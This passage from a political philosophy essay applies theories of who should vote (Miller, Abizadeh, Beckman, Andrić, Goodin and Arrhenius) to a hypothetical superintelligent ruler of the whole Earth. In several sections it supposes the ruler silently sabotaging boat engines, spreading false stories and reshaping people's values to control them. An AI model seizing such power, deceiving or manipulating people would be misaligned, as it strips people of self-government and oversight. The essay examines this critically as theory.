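This position is better than the 2010 one because Miller no longer needs to ask whether each law commands or forbids. A citizen can claim a say in the law of murder or trespass because that law is part of a body of law that shapes her life, so the objection about criminal law largely no longer applies. Most foreigners still get no vote, since another country's border law is usually a very small part of what shapes their lives.

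It is also rather vague, because Miller does not say how much a body of law must shape a person's life before they can claim a vote. French border law has hardly shaped the life of the sister in Tunis, but it may have shaped her brother's more than anything his own government has done. Perhaps that gives the mechanic a claim against France, which Miller would not want to concede. Miller could reply that being turned away from one country is not like living under its laws. That is plausible, but a claim to a vote then seems to depend on how much of a person's life someone governs, not just on how much difference they make to it.

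### Mendoza on guns and wallets

Miller used his 2010 distinction between coercion and prevention again in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), where he wrote that immigration authorities are not trying to direct the lives of the people they exclude. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, illustrates the distinction with two men who each put a gun to your head. One demands your wallet, while the other only tells you not to touch his. Miller's account treats the first case as coercion and the second as prevention, because in the second you can walk away with your life and do as you like. On his account, prevention needs less justification because it compromises autonomy less.

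Mendoza thinks that this lower standard does harm. In 1994 the United States adopted "prevention-through-deterrence", a strategy that aimed to make illegal crossings so difficult and dangerous that people would not try them. Mendoza cites the migration scholar Wayne Cornelius, who counted at least 3,218 deaths on the border with Mexico between 1995 and the mid-2000s. Cornelius estimated that the strategy had been more than ten times deadlier to Mexican migrants in that decade than the Berlin Wall was to East Germans in 28 years. Miller would presumably regret the deaths, but Mendoza argues that Miller would still have to classify the strategy as prevention, because the government did not force anyone into the desert and left people the option of staying at home.

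The label can also deprive people of legal protection. In *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not sentence a Chinese man to sixty days' hard labour without a jury trial, but could deport him without one because deportation was only an administrative matter. Mendoza writes that the United States now puts about 400,000 people a year in immigration detention, often without the safeguards criminal defendants have. He wants courts to treat detention and the prospect of deportation as coercive, and to give people facing either one speedy hearings and lawyers.

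This doesn't prove that the distinction between coercion and prevention is mistaken. Miller could say that prevention is sometimes cruel, and that people facing deportation should have lawyers, while still denying that they should have votes. But it is a good reason to be careful about what officials can excuse by calling it prevention. Suppose a minimal enforcer shuts a biologist out of her laboratory because it has calculated that her research could start an epidemic. She could still teach or work in another branch of science. If prevention needs little justification when it leaves people other options, the enforcer might not even owe her a hearing.

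Miller moves from the one case of the imaginary barrier to the general claim that closing borders is "properly understood as preventative". Edward Hall, a political theorist, objects in *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024) that most of what real states do to close their borders is coercive, so Miller has mistaken an anomaly for the essence of border closure. This is a fair objection to a theory about states, which have never built such a barrier, but a superintelligence might be able to build as many as it liked.

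### The minimal enforcer and the full governor

A minimal enforcer and a full governor both owe everyone a democratic justification under Abizadeh's test, but Miller's 2010 test distinguishes them. The enforcer's bans remove very few options, and most people have never wanted to do what it forbids. Even a general who longs to invade a neighbouring country could still stand for parliament or write his memoirs, so his range of options is probably adequate. It seems the enforcer might therefore owe nobody a vote. A full governor tells people where to live or what work to do. These commands leave a person few alternatives, so it would owe everyone a vote.

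But a minimal enforcer probably could not do its job with prohibitions alone. To prevent mass killing, it might have to order virologists to register their experiments and open their freezers to inspection. These are specific demands backed by force, which is what Miller meant by coercion in 2010. Virologists might therefore be the only people entitled to a say over the ruler, which would be a very strange way to define the demos.

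The 2020 test is harder to apply, because Miller now counts options that a power protects as well as those that it shuts off. A farmer on a disputed frontier that armies have crossed three times in her life can plant walnut trees and expect to harvest them once the enforcer has banned war. The enforcer has never told her to do anything, but it may have shaped her life more than her own government has. A schoolteacher in a country that had been at peace for a century might hardly notice the ban. Miller might say that a handful of bans falls well short of a battery of laws, and that neither woman has a claim to a vote. But his reason for giving people a vote was the risk of domination. That risk depends on what the enforcer could do to the two women, and it could do the same things to both.

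In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller also argues that even outright coercion does not always require including the coerced in the demos. He describes a group of women who set up a recreation club to get away from men staring at them. A few men won't keep away, so the women hire guards, who sometimes have to throw them out. Nobody would think that these men should have a say in the club's policies. People who use force to defend rights must be able to justify it, but Miller denies that this requires giving their opponents a vote. A ban on mass killing clearly defends rights, so on this argument, enforcing it would not require giving a vote to the people it coerces.

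The club, however, exists within a legal order that its members did not create. The law allows women-only clubs and limits what the guards may do, and the men can vote on that law like anyone else. Abizadeh made the same reply about the neighbour and the householder. The reply does not work for a ruler of the whole Earth, because there is no higher law in which its subjects could have a say. Such a ruler is more like the legislature that wrote sections 40 and 41 than the householder who relies on them. Even a ban on war has to be interpreted. If one country dams a river and leaves another without water, or a province takes up arms to secede, the enforcer must decide whether that is a war, and millions of people who would never kill anybody will have to live with the decision.

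### Options that the ruler could withdraw

A migrant whom one state turns away usually has a home country and perhaps other places to try. Miller's arguments about immigration depend on this. Miller (2015), in *Is there a human right to immigrate?*, holds that people have a right to a range of options that meets their generic human interests, not to the particular things they want. For example, the right to food does not include a right to good sushi, and our interest in forming a loving relationship does not give a man the right to settle wherever a woman called Amélie lives. People whose own societies fail to provide an adequate range may have a claim to move to some country that does, but not to any country they choose. Miller says that this claim could be met if Canada took in everyone from such places and every other country admitted none of them.

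Under a ruler no one can escape, there is no other country, such as Canada, to go to. People's range of options need not shrink, and might well be wider than it is now, but the ruler could take any of those options away. When Germany refuses entry to a nurse from Ghana, she may still have her job in Accra, her church and her marriage, none of which depends much on Germany's goodwill. When the ruler forbids her something, she can keep her job and her church only because it has chosen not to forbid those too.

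A range of options can be adequate even if someone might withdraw it. The Danish parliament could in principle ban most of what Danes enjoy doing, and few people think that Danes therefore lack an adequate range. But this would be very hard to do, because voters would remove the government, judges and police officers might refuse to cooperate, and many people would move to Sweden. None of these obstacles would stop a ruler that nobody could resist or escape. Unless its builders had given it limits that it could not remove, people would have to rely on it continuing to want to leave them alone.

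Several of Miller's own views suggest that people need options they can count on. He explains why it matters that individuals decide things for themselves by describing someone who forms a plan, pursues it over the years and can eventually tell a reasonably coherent story about what she has done. That would be difficult if any part of her plan might become illegal next week. He also holds that a resident has a right not to be deported, even if she would lose little by leaving, because people in general have an interest in security of residence. And he defends free movement within a country partly as a protection against threats that a state poses to its own citizens. He thinks these threats have no counterpart internationally, but a single ruler of the whole Earth would create one.

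The ruler might also keep people's options adequate by changing what they value. Abizadeh notes that a person's range can improve without any new options if she comes to care about the ones she already has. A ruler could close the universities and persuade everyone to prefer gardening. Miller's own example shows why this would be objectionable. Someone offers to reprogramme you painlessly overnight, so that you wake up with new beliefs and values, the ability to reflect on them and a sufficiently wide range of options. Miller thinks most of us would refuse, because we value the self-determination of the people we are now. So he cannot judge a ruler only by whether its subjects have enough options to suit the tastes they end up with.

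How much of Miller's position holds therefore depends on whether the ruler can expand its own prohibitions. If its builders had somehow made it incapable of ever forbidding more than war and mass killing, people's options might be more secure than under any existing state. Miller could then still say that it owed the schoolteacher no vote, though Abizadeh would disagree because it would still threaten her with force under rules she had no part in making. But if the ruler could add prohibitions whenever it liked, "minimal" would describe only what it had chosen to do so far. The schoolteacher would run the same risk of domination as the subjects of a full governor, and by Miller's own reasoning a vote is supposed to protect her against that risk.

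## What it means to be subject to a ruler that need not threaten

Abizadeh and Miller disagree about which threats entitle people to a say, but both have states in mind. States make threats partly because they cannot be everywhere. The Norwegian coastguard cannot watch every boat, so Norway publishes its fishing rules and punishes people it catches breaking them. A superintelligent ruler might not need such threats. If being subject to the ruler meant being threatened by it, the ruler could have fewer subjects as it became more powerful.

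Suppose the ruler wants people to stop catching cod in the Barents Sea. It could publish a law against cod fishing and imprison anyone who breaks it. It could instead secretly make boats' engines fail near the cod, so that the crews blame the fuel. It could make sure nobody wants to go, perhaps by making farmed fish very cheap, offering the crews better work ashore or spreading a false story that the cod are poisonous. Or it could advise people to leave the cod alone for ten years, and everyone might agree because its advice has always turned out well.

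The cod are equally safe in all four cases, but whether a woman who runs a boat out of Vardø, on the Norwegian coast, is subject to the ruler depends on the method the ruler uses and on what "subject" means. There is no agreed definition, and in Bowman's volume, Goodin and Arrhenius consider several definitions of being subject to a law and reject them all.

### Bound by law

The simplest answer is that people are subject to the laws that bind them. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) defines this version precisely as the claim that a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if the decision legally binds that person. If the ruler publishes its cod law, and if its rules count as law at all, the woman in Vardø is subject to that law even if she only ever fishes for crab. In the other three cases there is no law, so she isn't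 subject to anything.

Andrić thinks that this version also includes people it should leave out. He imagines a country called Bureaucracia with a very detailed traffic law. Its neighbour, Lazyland, passes a single statute giving that law legal force in Lazyland instead of writing its own. Bureaucracia then considers a speed limit for its highways that would also bind drivers in Lazyland, who strongly oppose it. Yet it seems that Bureaucracia may decide without them, since Lazyland chose to copy its rules and Bureaucracia never set out to govern Lazyland. Andrić compares this to a man who has resolved to copy everything another man does. The other man may buy a red hat without first asking whether his imitator would prefer a blue one.

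One could object that only Lazyland's own statute binds its drivers, so they already have a vote on the law that matters. Either way, the verdict that they have no complaint depends on Lazyland being able to repeal the statute at any time. If it could not, we would probably be much less sure of that verdict.

### Exposed to coercion

Under Andrić's second version of the principle, which is based on force rather than law, a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if he or she is exposed to coercion by the state that implements it. He uses a modified traffic case to argue that this version fails too. That kind of case needs two states, though. For a single ruler, a more pressing question is what counts as coercion when the ruler makes no threats.

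Abizadeh's reply to Miller is more helpful here than his original article because it distinguishes three ways a state coerces people. The first is communicative coercion, such as the threat in Canada's murder law, which puts pressure on a person's will and so cannot work on people who have never heard of the threat. The second is the officers' readiness to use force. Section 25 of the Canadian Criminal Code authorises them to use as much force as they need to enforce the law, and Abizadeh calls this noncommunicative because it exposes people to coercion whether or not anyone has told them. The third, also noncommunicative, is the actual use of force, as when officers push someone, hold them or lock them up. Abizadeh calls the officers' watchful readiness "invigilation", a word he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit. This readiness is why his secret directive counts as coercion, since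 an order to seize anyone who enters a certain building is just as dangerous to a passer-by who cannot know about it.

The failing engines seem to count as physical force, which Abizadeh defines as acting on a person's body or restricting the space in which it can move. A boat that stops outside the fishing grounds restricts where its crew can go, so the ruler uses force on crews who try to reach the cod. Crews who stay in harbour are also exposed to coercion, because the ruler is ready to stop them.

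The first complication is that a superintelligence might both authorise force and use it, without issuing even a secret directive, whereas in a state one body authorises force and others use it. Abizadeh would then have to base his argument on the ruler's readiness to act, which seems to be the important part anyway. The second is that the ruler might never touch the boat. It could lose every order for cod nets or make the bank's computer turn down loans for larger vessels, and neither restricts the space in which anyone can move. Abizadeh says in a note that "other preemptive techniques may also qualify as coercive", but he does not say which. Such techniques would matter little in a theory of ordinary policing, but they might be most of what this ruler does.

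Cheap farmed fish, better jobs and advice are harder to call coercive. On this account, a ruler that uses only these to keep the woman in Vardø from fishing for cod does not make her its subject, unless it would stop her boat if she went anyway.

### Claimed authority

Beckman (2023) takes a different approach in *The Boundaries of Democracy*. He starts from the fact that a chess club can be democratic without coercing anyone, and he wants a single account of subjection that covers clubs, companies and states. He argues that people are subject to a body's decisions when it claims the right to regulate their conduct and has what Raz calls de facto authority.

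Beckman explains the claim by comparing a stamp club with a gang of terrorists. When the terrorists announce a bomb, people have excellent reasons to stay away, but they have no duty to obey the gang, and the gang does not claim that they do. When the club decides to meet only on Tuesdays, it claims that its members ought to treat the matter as settled. The club claims to give them what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on other reasons.

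A body has de facto authority, on Beckman's definition, only if it meets two conditions:

1. It claims legitimate authority, meaning a moral right to make decisions that others must follow.
2. Enough people believe that it has this authority.

Raz treated either condition as sufficient, but Beckman requires both. He imagines a man who asks a shopkeeper why the shop is closed on Sundays. The shopkeeper mistakes him for an official and promises to open. The man has not exercised authority, because he never meant to give an order. An employer whose claims no employee accepts also has no authority, because her claims cannot regulate anyone's behaviour. For legal systems, Beckman relaxes the second condition a little: enough people must accept the law as binding and not believe that its authority is illegitimate.

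People who reject the authority are still subject to it. In a country where guests are expected to take off their shoes, it would be odd to say that the norm applies only to guests who do so. Similarly, once enough people accept a legal system, its claims also extend to those who don't.

Beckman rejects what he calls the brute force account, on which being subject to a state means being exposed to its force. He compares sanctions to torrential rain, which may keep people indoors but does not put them under an obligation to stay there. He is willing to consider the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's view that a legal system must be able to enforce its laws to exist. But he points out that this would determine only which legal systems exist, not who is subject to them.

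If the ruler published its cod law and enough people accepted its right to do so, everyone it addressed the law to would be subject to it. If all of humanity obeyed only out of fear, the ruler would have no subjects in Beckman's sense, however many people it imprisoned. It would have none in the silent case either, because it would have claimed nothing.

Beckman's treatment of advice is more plausible. A colleague who advises someone to give a lecture does not claim the authority of an employer who tells her to give it. Likewise, a recipe may be authoritative about how to make muffins without requiring anyone to bake. Beckman calls this epistemic authority, authority about what to believe, and thinks it gives nobody a claim to take part. A health department that is expert on a virus has only this kind of authority until it also claims the right to decide what people must do.

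The table applies the three accounts to the woman in Vardø.

| How the ruler protects the cod | Is she legally bound? | Is she exposed to coercion? | Is she subject to claimed authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published law with penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough people accept the ruler's authority |
| Silent prevention | No | Yes if it uses physical force; otherwise unclear | No |
| Arranged incentives, options or beliefs | No | Not unless the ruler would use force if they failed | No |
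| Advice that everyone follows | No | Not unless the ruler would use force on people who ignored it | Not unless it also claims a right to obedience |

### A ruler without subjects

By Beckman's account, a ruler could lose all its subjects by deleting its laws and tampering with engines instead. This is troubling because the woman in Vardø would lose her claim to a say while being no freer to fish than before. She would also be unable to read the rule, argue about it or plan around it.

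Beckman objects to what he calls the moralised version of the all-subjected principle, on which people are subject only to decisions that they have a moral duty to obey. Nobody has a moral duty to obey unjust decisions, so people living under injustice would have no claim to take part. Such claims would then fail, he says, "where they are most needed". One could raise a similar objection to a theory on which people lose their claim when their ruler stops trying to justify itself.

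Beckman accepts that some tyrannies have no subjects in his sense. His example is the *Generalgouvernement*, the administration Germany set up in occupied Poland after the 1939 invasion. Its governor, Hans Frank, ruled by decree and set out to exterminate part of the population and exploit the rest. Beckman argues that officials engaged in this could not believe they had moral authority, so the regime could not claim any. The Poles who lived under it were therefore not subjects, and the principle gave them no claim to take part in the regime.

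Beckman denies that this is perverse. He understands the all-subjected principle as a conditional presumption. It applies to rule-making bodies that ought to be democratic, and it specifies whom they should include unless there is sufficient reason not to. There are obvious reasons to replace a tyranny with a legal order and strong reasons to make that order democratic, but he thinks we should not expect to derive them from a theory of inclusion.

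This is reasonable to say about occupied Poland, where the lack of a vote was far from the worst of people's troubles. Beckman could similarly say that the ruler's builders ought to give it public rules, and that everyone would then be a subject with a claim to take part. He also has a good answer about a ruler that defers to humans. If a human assembly claims authority over everyone, and enough people accept the claim, then everyone is subject to the assembly even if the ruler enforces its decisions silently.

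The reply is weaker when the ruler answers to nobody. The Poles could hope that someone would defeat the occupiers and restore a legal order, but under a superintelligent ruler that no one can escape, only the ruler itself could create one. The ruler might also be kind, which would make the reasons for ending its rule less obvious than the reasons for ending Frank's. People living under it might want to complain that it makes every decision without them. Beckman can agree that this is bad, but he cannot call it a failure to include the ruler's subjects.

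Abizadeh can say more because he separates the rule of law from democratic legitimacy. He holds that a state may use force only under public, general and impartially applied laws, and that the people subject to those laws must have had a right to take part in making them. The silent ruler violates the first requirement. The second requirement is, strictly, also about laws, but one of Abizadeh's reasons for it is that laws subject people to coercion. Unannounced force also subjects people to coercion, so the lack of a law looks like a further wrong rather than a reason to deny them a right to take part.

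### An argument from self-government

To choose between the accounts, it helps to know why subjects should have a say at all. In a chapter of Bowman's volume, Andrić tries to derive the all-subjected principle from the concept of democracy. He starts from the platitude that democracy is government of the people by the same people, and adds the ideal that a group should be entitled to govern itself. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

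1. One group should be entitled to govern another if and only if the two have exactly the same members.
2. Democratic groups govern by making democratic decisions, so one group should be entitled to make democratic decisions over another if and only if it should be entitled to govern it.
3. It follows that a group should be entitled to make democratic decisions over another if and only if they have exactly the same members.
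4. Democratic decision-making gives each member of the group an equal right to take part. So a group should be entitled to make a decision if and only if it consists of all and only the people who should be entitled to take part in it.
5. Therefore, a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if he or she belongs to the group over whom it is made.

If making a decision "over" people means binding or coercing them, the conclusion is the all-subjected principle. Andrić stresses that the principle concerns only who is included in making a decision, so human rights, for example, might still forbid a properly constituted group from making certain decisions.

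His formal version has a small gap. The first premise compares all the members of two groups, but the notation drops "for any individual" by the third step. If we restore those words, we can infer who should take part only when the right group is already deciding. If one country's parliament governed the world, we could conclude that its electorate was wrong, but not who should replace it. The gap is easy to close. If only the people a decision governs should be entitled to make it, then they should take part, whoever is making it now.

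Someone could use the same argument to reach the all-affected principle, starting from the ideal that groups should determine their own affairs. Andrić answers with a case in which a large state votes to attack a smaller one. A defender of the all-affected principle might say that the smaller state's citizens should have had votes. Andrić replies that the attack would still be wrong if they had votes and the larger population outvoted them, and he concludes that their exclusion was not what made it wrong. He seems right about the main wrong, though excluding them could have been a lesser wrong.

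Another objection is that a vote gives hardly anyone control over a large democracy, let alone one with billions of members. Andrić accepts this and says that the group as a whole governs itself. But Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen point out that the group would presumably still govern itself if it left one person out, so collective self-government cannot explain why that person should be included. Andrić suggests that a group that leaves out one of the people it governs may be only almost self-governing, and that this falls short of self-government just as almost winning a tournament falls short of winning it.

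The argument depends on what it means to govern someone. In the chapter, Andrić takes it to mean binding or coercing them, although his 2020 article argued that neither reading identifies the right people. The platitude he starts from seems to support a reading broader than either. If the ruler decides that no boat from Vardø will catch cod and makes sure that none does, it governs cod fishing there in any ordinary sense of the word. It makes little difference whether the ruler uses a statute, a faulty engine or a story about poison.

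### Manipulation and readiness to act

The reason behind the coercion account also applies to manipulation. Abizadeh objects to threats because they take away independence, and in Raz's theory manipulation can take it away too. Abizadeh's examples are all about force, but his complaint about the happy servant's master, who would use her body for his own purposes, also fits a ruler that manipulates. When the ruler spreads its false story, it uses the woman's fear of poisoning for a purpose that isn't hers.

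Extending the account this way need not conflict with his theory. He presents coercion as only part of the reason people should have a say in the laws they live under, and he allows that someone could accept the principle for other reasons.

If people can be subject to a ruler that never threatens them, every kind of influence might seem to count as subjection. A fish farm that cuts its prices makes a woman less likely to go fishing for cod, but nobody thinks this makes her subject to the farm. If it did, the all-subjected principle would be hard to distinguish from the all-affected principle. A ruler could cut prices by the same amount, so the difference must lie elsewhere, plausibly in what each would do if she went fishing anyway. The farm would have to accept her choice. A ruler determined to save the cod might offer her a better job, then spread a rumour, and finally disable her boat's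 engine. In that case she was subject to the ruler from the start, even if it only had to use the gentlest of these methods, lower fish prices, to make her comply.

This test of what the ruler would do if people didn't comply is close to Abizadeh's idea of invigilation, except that the ruler may stand ready with means other than force. The test also applies to advice. If the ruler would do nothing to people who ignored its advice, those who follow it are like the Lazylanders, who adopted someone else's rules and can drop them. But if it would stop them from ignoring the advice, for example by stopping their boats, they are already its subjects. Deception is an exception, because a ruler that lies to people to control what they do takes away some of their independence even if it would give up once the lie failed.

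So the coercion account works best for a very capable ruler, provided that it does not require a threat and covers manipulation and other means of control besides physical force. The accounts based on law and on claimed authority work fairly well for states because states usually have to tell people what to do, and few could last long if nobody accepted their right to do so. Beckman defines a claim to authority as regulating behaviour only if some people accept it. That is true of claims, but a superintelligence could regulate behaviour without claiming authority.

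An awkward consequence of the broader account is that people may not know whether they are subjects. To someone on the quay in Vardø, advice that the ruler would enforce looks exactly like advice that it would not. Watching people follow the advice would not reveal which kind it was. Either someone would have to ignore it, or the ruler would have to disclose, in a way that people could check, what it would do if someone did.

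## Who is counted when jurisdiction is universal

Nearly everyone on Earth would be subject to the ruler, at least if people count as its subjects whenever it is ready to stop them. Critics of the all-subjected principle have complained that it includes too many people even under ordinary states, and its defenders have worked hard to reduce the number. If one power really does rule everybody, it is less obvious that the number should be reduced.

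### Laws for the whole world

Many people prefer the all-subjected principle to the all-affected principle because it seems to leave electorates roughly as they are. Goodin argued against this belief in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016), to which Miller replied. Goodin and Arrhenius later gave further examples of laws that apply to everybody in a chapter for Bowman's volume. Any state's courts could traditionally try pirates. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give "material support" to terrorists, and laws against bribing officials, child sexual abuse and crimes against humanity often have a similar reach.

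*Extraterritoriality's Empire* lists several grounds on which a state may make such laws and regulate what foreigners do abroad, for example that their conduct has substantial effects at home, harms the state's nationals or threatens its security. If everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it, a dentist in Osaka should apparently have a vote on American terrorism law. *Who Should Decide?* reports that, according to several scholars, both principles would radically expand who gets a vote.

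Andrić replies that including everyone is then the correct result. Democrats object to governing people without giving them a say, and a state does this when it makes laws for foreigners abroad who have no vote. It can avoid the problem by not making such laws. The all-affected principle gives a state no similar option, because almost any law affects people everywhere. On Goodin's version, even a state that made no laws would have to include them, because of the laws it could have made. Andrić allows that other ideals might justify a worldwide law without a worldwide vote, but thinks it would still be a loss in democratic terms.

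### Narrow, wide and mixed scope

Goodin and Arrhenius argue that ordinary laws also raise the problem because of their logical form. A law usually has a jurisdiction condition, which specifies whom the state claims authority over, and often a content condition, which specifies which of those people or their acts the law applies to. For example, in 1917 the United States ordered men aged 21 to 30 to register for military service. Residence in the United States was the jurisdiction condition, and sex and age were content conditions.

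We can read either kind of condition in two ways. Let x be a person, y the conditions and Ox the obligation that the law imposes on x:

- Narrow scope: for all x, if y, then Ox.
- Wide scope: for all x, Ox if y.

The two look almost identical, but on the narrow reading the condition determines who has the obligation, while on the wide reading everyone has the obligation and the condition is part of what it requires. So on the narrow reading, the 1917 law imposed an obligation only on American residents who were men of the right age. On the wide reading, it also placed a grandmother in Lima under the obligation "if you are a man of 25 living in the United States, register." She complied by doing nothing, but she was still subject to the law and so had a claim to vote on it.

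There is also a mixed reading, which treats jurisdiction conditions (yj) narrowly and content conditions (yc) widely:

- Mixed scope: for all x, if yj, then Ox if yc.

Goodin and Arrhenius imagine a Swedish law that forbids anyone living in Sweden to operate an online betting site. The law subjects only people in Sweden who run such sites if we read both conditions narrowly, and the whole world if we read both widely. A mixed reading, narrow on residence and wide on activity, counts everyone living in Sweden, including those who have never placed a bet, and leaves out Australians. This is close to Sweden's actual electorate, so the mixed reading is the most promising for anyone who wants the principle to match existing practice. A fully narrow reading would match it badly, since Swedes who never drive would have no vote on a law about drivers' seat belts.

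But Goodin and Arrhenius think this success is partly circular. Defenders of the principle were supposed to show that it leads to roughly today's electorates, and they can't show this by choosing whichever reading produces those electorates. The result also depends on how the law is worded. If it instead forbids anyone, wherever they live, to operate a betting site in Sweden, the Swedish courts could try an Australian who opened one there. All Australians would then be subject to the law.

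### Abizadeh's answer and Inoue's repair

Abizadeh's position is particularly awkward because his argument about borders works only if foreigners are subject to a state's border law but not to its parking regulations. In a 2021 article in *Analysis* on the logical structure of coercive laws, he responds by reading jurisdictional limits narrowly, so that a border law requires something of people abroad but a parking rule does not.

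Inoue (2023), in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, agrees with Abizadeh about borders but finds this way of limiting the principle implausible. He proposes two conditions, either of which is enough to give a person a vote. One corresponds to the narrow reading and the other to a qualified version of the wide reading. The qualification matters because an unqualified wide reading would again include everyone in the world. Inoue uses the idea of minimum autonomy, and a test based on it could plausibly include a migrant whom a border law keeps from a tolerable life while excluding an Australian who will never park in Malmö.

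Both proposals are meant to include some foreigners but not all. Under a ruler of the whole Earth, no one is a foreigner, so the question becomes whether everyone should have a say in every rule.

### Three rules for eight billion people

Suppose the ruler governs 8 billion people and has made only three rules. The numbers are invented, and the count ignores age. The first rule forbids anyone to make or keep weapons of mass destruction. The second forbids the 40,000 residents of one bay to fish with nets in spring. The third requires anyone who operates a large data centre to let the ruler inspect it, and there are 2,000 such operators. The demos for each rule would be as follows.

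| Rule | Narrow scope | Wide scope | Mixed scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Fishing rule | 40,000 | 8 billion | 40,000 if residence is a jurisdiction condition; 8 billion if it is a content condition |
| Data-centre rule | 2,000 | 8 billion | 8 billion |

All three readings count everyone as subject to the weapons ban. The ban applies to the grandmother in Lima as fully as to anyone else, so giving her a vote on it does not seem absurd in the way that giving her a vote on American conscription did. Critics of the all-subjected principle also relied on comparing its results with existing electorates, but a new ruler of the whole Earth has none. Goodin and Arrhenius distinguish what a law purports to do from what it does. A Swedish statute addressed to all humanity might be mostly bluster, since Sweden may have no authority over most people and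 little means of enforcing the statute against them. The ruler, however, could enforce its ban in Lima as easily as anywhere else.

This does not justify the wide reading in general. On that reading, the bay's residents would cast one in every 200,000 votes on their own fishing rule. That seems wrong even if we set aside how existing states do things, because people elsewhere could overrule the residents about their livelihood without restricting themselves.

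The narrow reading fails on the third rule, since it would let 2,000 operators decide whether anyone may inspect them. Goodin and Arrhenius similarly ask whether only polluters should vote on a pollution law, and not the people who drink the water. The mixed reading includes everyone, but for an odd reason. It gives a bus driver in Nairobi a vote because she might one day operate a data centre, although she is presumably worried about what somebody else might do with one.

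Because of cases like this, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle be treated as a subset of the all-affected principle. That would naturally explain the bus driver's claim, but it would also bring back the difficulty of deciding whose interests are too slight to count. Another explanation is that the ruler governs her, so she has a claim to a say in how it uses its power, including whom it inspects. But then her claim rests on her subjection to the ruler as a whole.

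### One electorate or many

Andrić considers and rejects a version of the principle on which people should take part in a decision if and only if it is made by a state to whose decisions they are normally subject. A practical advantage of this version is that one electoral register is enough if everyone is normally subject to the ruler's decisions. The narrow reading needs three registers for three rules, and a full governor with 100,000 rules might need nearly 100,000.

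For states, it is hard to say how much subjection should give someone a claim to a vote. Miller suggested in 2009 that outsiders have a presumptive claim if a demos subjects them to its laws, "or a significant portion of them". This handles tourists well, along with foreigners subject to only one or two of a state's laws.

Goodin and Arrhenius object first that there is no good way to count laws, because one long statute can impose exactly the same duties as ten short ones. In the example, the bus driver is subject to one rule in three, or 33 per cent. The ruler could change that share without changing anything about her life. If it replaced the weapons ban with ten separate bans on ten kinds of weapon, she would be subject to ten rules in twelve, or 83 per cent. If it kept the single weapons ban and divided the fishing rule into ten, she would be subject to one rule in twelve, or 8 per cent.

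They also object that counting laws is the wrong measure. A person might be subject to only a few of a state's laws, but these might carry the heaviest penalties or forbid what she most wants to do. A better threshold would have to depend on how important the laws are to her. Goodin and Arrhenius think this amounts to asking how much the laws affect her, which would make the all-subjected principle depend on the idea it was meant to replace.

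Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, tries to avoid this by measuring the impact of coercion on a person's autonomy, and concludes that would-be migrants should help make migration policy. Because he weighs only coercion, his approach need not merge the two principles, but it still requires a judgement about how great an impact is enough to include someone.

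Thresholds matter less under the ruler, because no one is only passing through its jurisdiction and at least one rule applies to everyone. A full governor would put everyone above any sensible threshold. It is less clear whether a minimal enforcer would. Everyone is subject to most of its rules, so Miller's 2009 test would probably include them all. But his later test requires that subjection shape a person's life, and three rules might shape very few lives.

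A single register also gives the whole world a vote on the bay. Goodin and Arrhenius consider an argument that this would do no harm. If people vote purely in their own interests, those with nothing at stake will stay at home or vote at random, and the random votes should cancel out, leaving the residents to decide. They admit that the assumption about voters is open to question, but for an electorate this large the argument fails even if the assumption is true.

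Suppose the other 8 billion people all vote by coin toss. Their votes would split almost evenly in percentage terms, but the gap between the two sides would have a standard deviation of about 89,000 votes, the square root of 8 billion. If all 40,000 residents voted the same way, they would still lose about one time in three. If they split 24,000 to 16,000, the side most of them chose would lose about 46% of the time.

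The outsiders would not all vote at random, either. If one in a hundred wanted cheap fish and voted for it, they would outnumber the residents by 2,000 to one. Letting people vote on a law that does not bind them can be as bad as excluding people it does bind. Goodin and Arrhenius mention apartheid South Africa, where only people who were not Black could vote on laws that applied solely to Black South Africans.

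### Where the bay's jurisdiction comes from

The mixed reading would protect the residents if living by the bay were a jurisdiction condition. For a state, borders usually settle whether a condition is of that kind. "Living in Sweden" is a jurisdiction condition because Sweden's general authority over residents stops at its border, however its parliament words a particular law. The ruler's authority covers the whole world, so living by the bay looks, strictly speaking, like a content condition in a worldwide law. Under the mixed reading, all 8 billion people would then get a vote.

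The wording of a rule can also change who is counted. Instead of forbidding residents to use nets, the ruler could forbid anyone to use nets in the bay. If nobody from elsewhere fishes there, the two rules stop the same boats. But the second binds everyone on Earth, even on the narrow reading, so the demos grows from 40,000 to 8 billion. Whoever drafts the rules could therefore word them to get the electorate most likely to approve them.

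Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that subjection comes in degrees, and that someone who would have to take two steps to break a law is less subject to it than someone who would have to take one. A resident only has to put out a net, but a woman in Nairobi would first have to move to the bay. This supports giving residents more say, but it does not separate jurisdiction from content. The same woman is two steps from breaking the data-centre rule, since she would have to become an operator and then refuse an inspection. Counting steps would reduce her say in that rule too, even though it was the one case in which including everybody seemed right.

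National parliaments already face a version of this problem. A parliament can pass a law about one harbour, and voters from the whole country share control over that law. Miller gives the example of Oxford City Council, which can decide about rubbish collection but not about health services. Oxford is a separate jurisdiction for rubbish collection because its council has the power to decide about it, and the wording of a by-law could not create or remove that power.

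Beckman argues that how far a state's legal authority extends depends on the legal institutions that determine what the law is. He rejects the view that it ends at the state's territory, since states tax some earnings abroad and their laws protect their diplomats in other countries. He also rejects the views that it extends to all conduct that fits the wording of a law, or as far as the state can use force.

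The accounts based on territory and force would both make the whole Earth one jurisdiction under the ruler. Beckman's account allows a smaller one if, for example, a bay council or court had the final word on local fishing. But the ruler would have to treat that body's decisions as final, and the residents could not force it to. A ruler that did defer would need instructions about which decisions belonged to the bay. People elsewhere might reasonably want a say in those instructions, since fish that spawn in the bay may feed a town 500 kilometres away. They could have a say in whether the residents should control fishing without also voting on each fishing decision.

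### Laws without an end date

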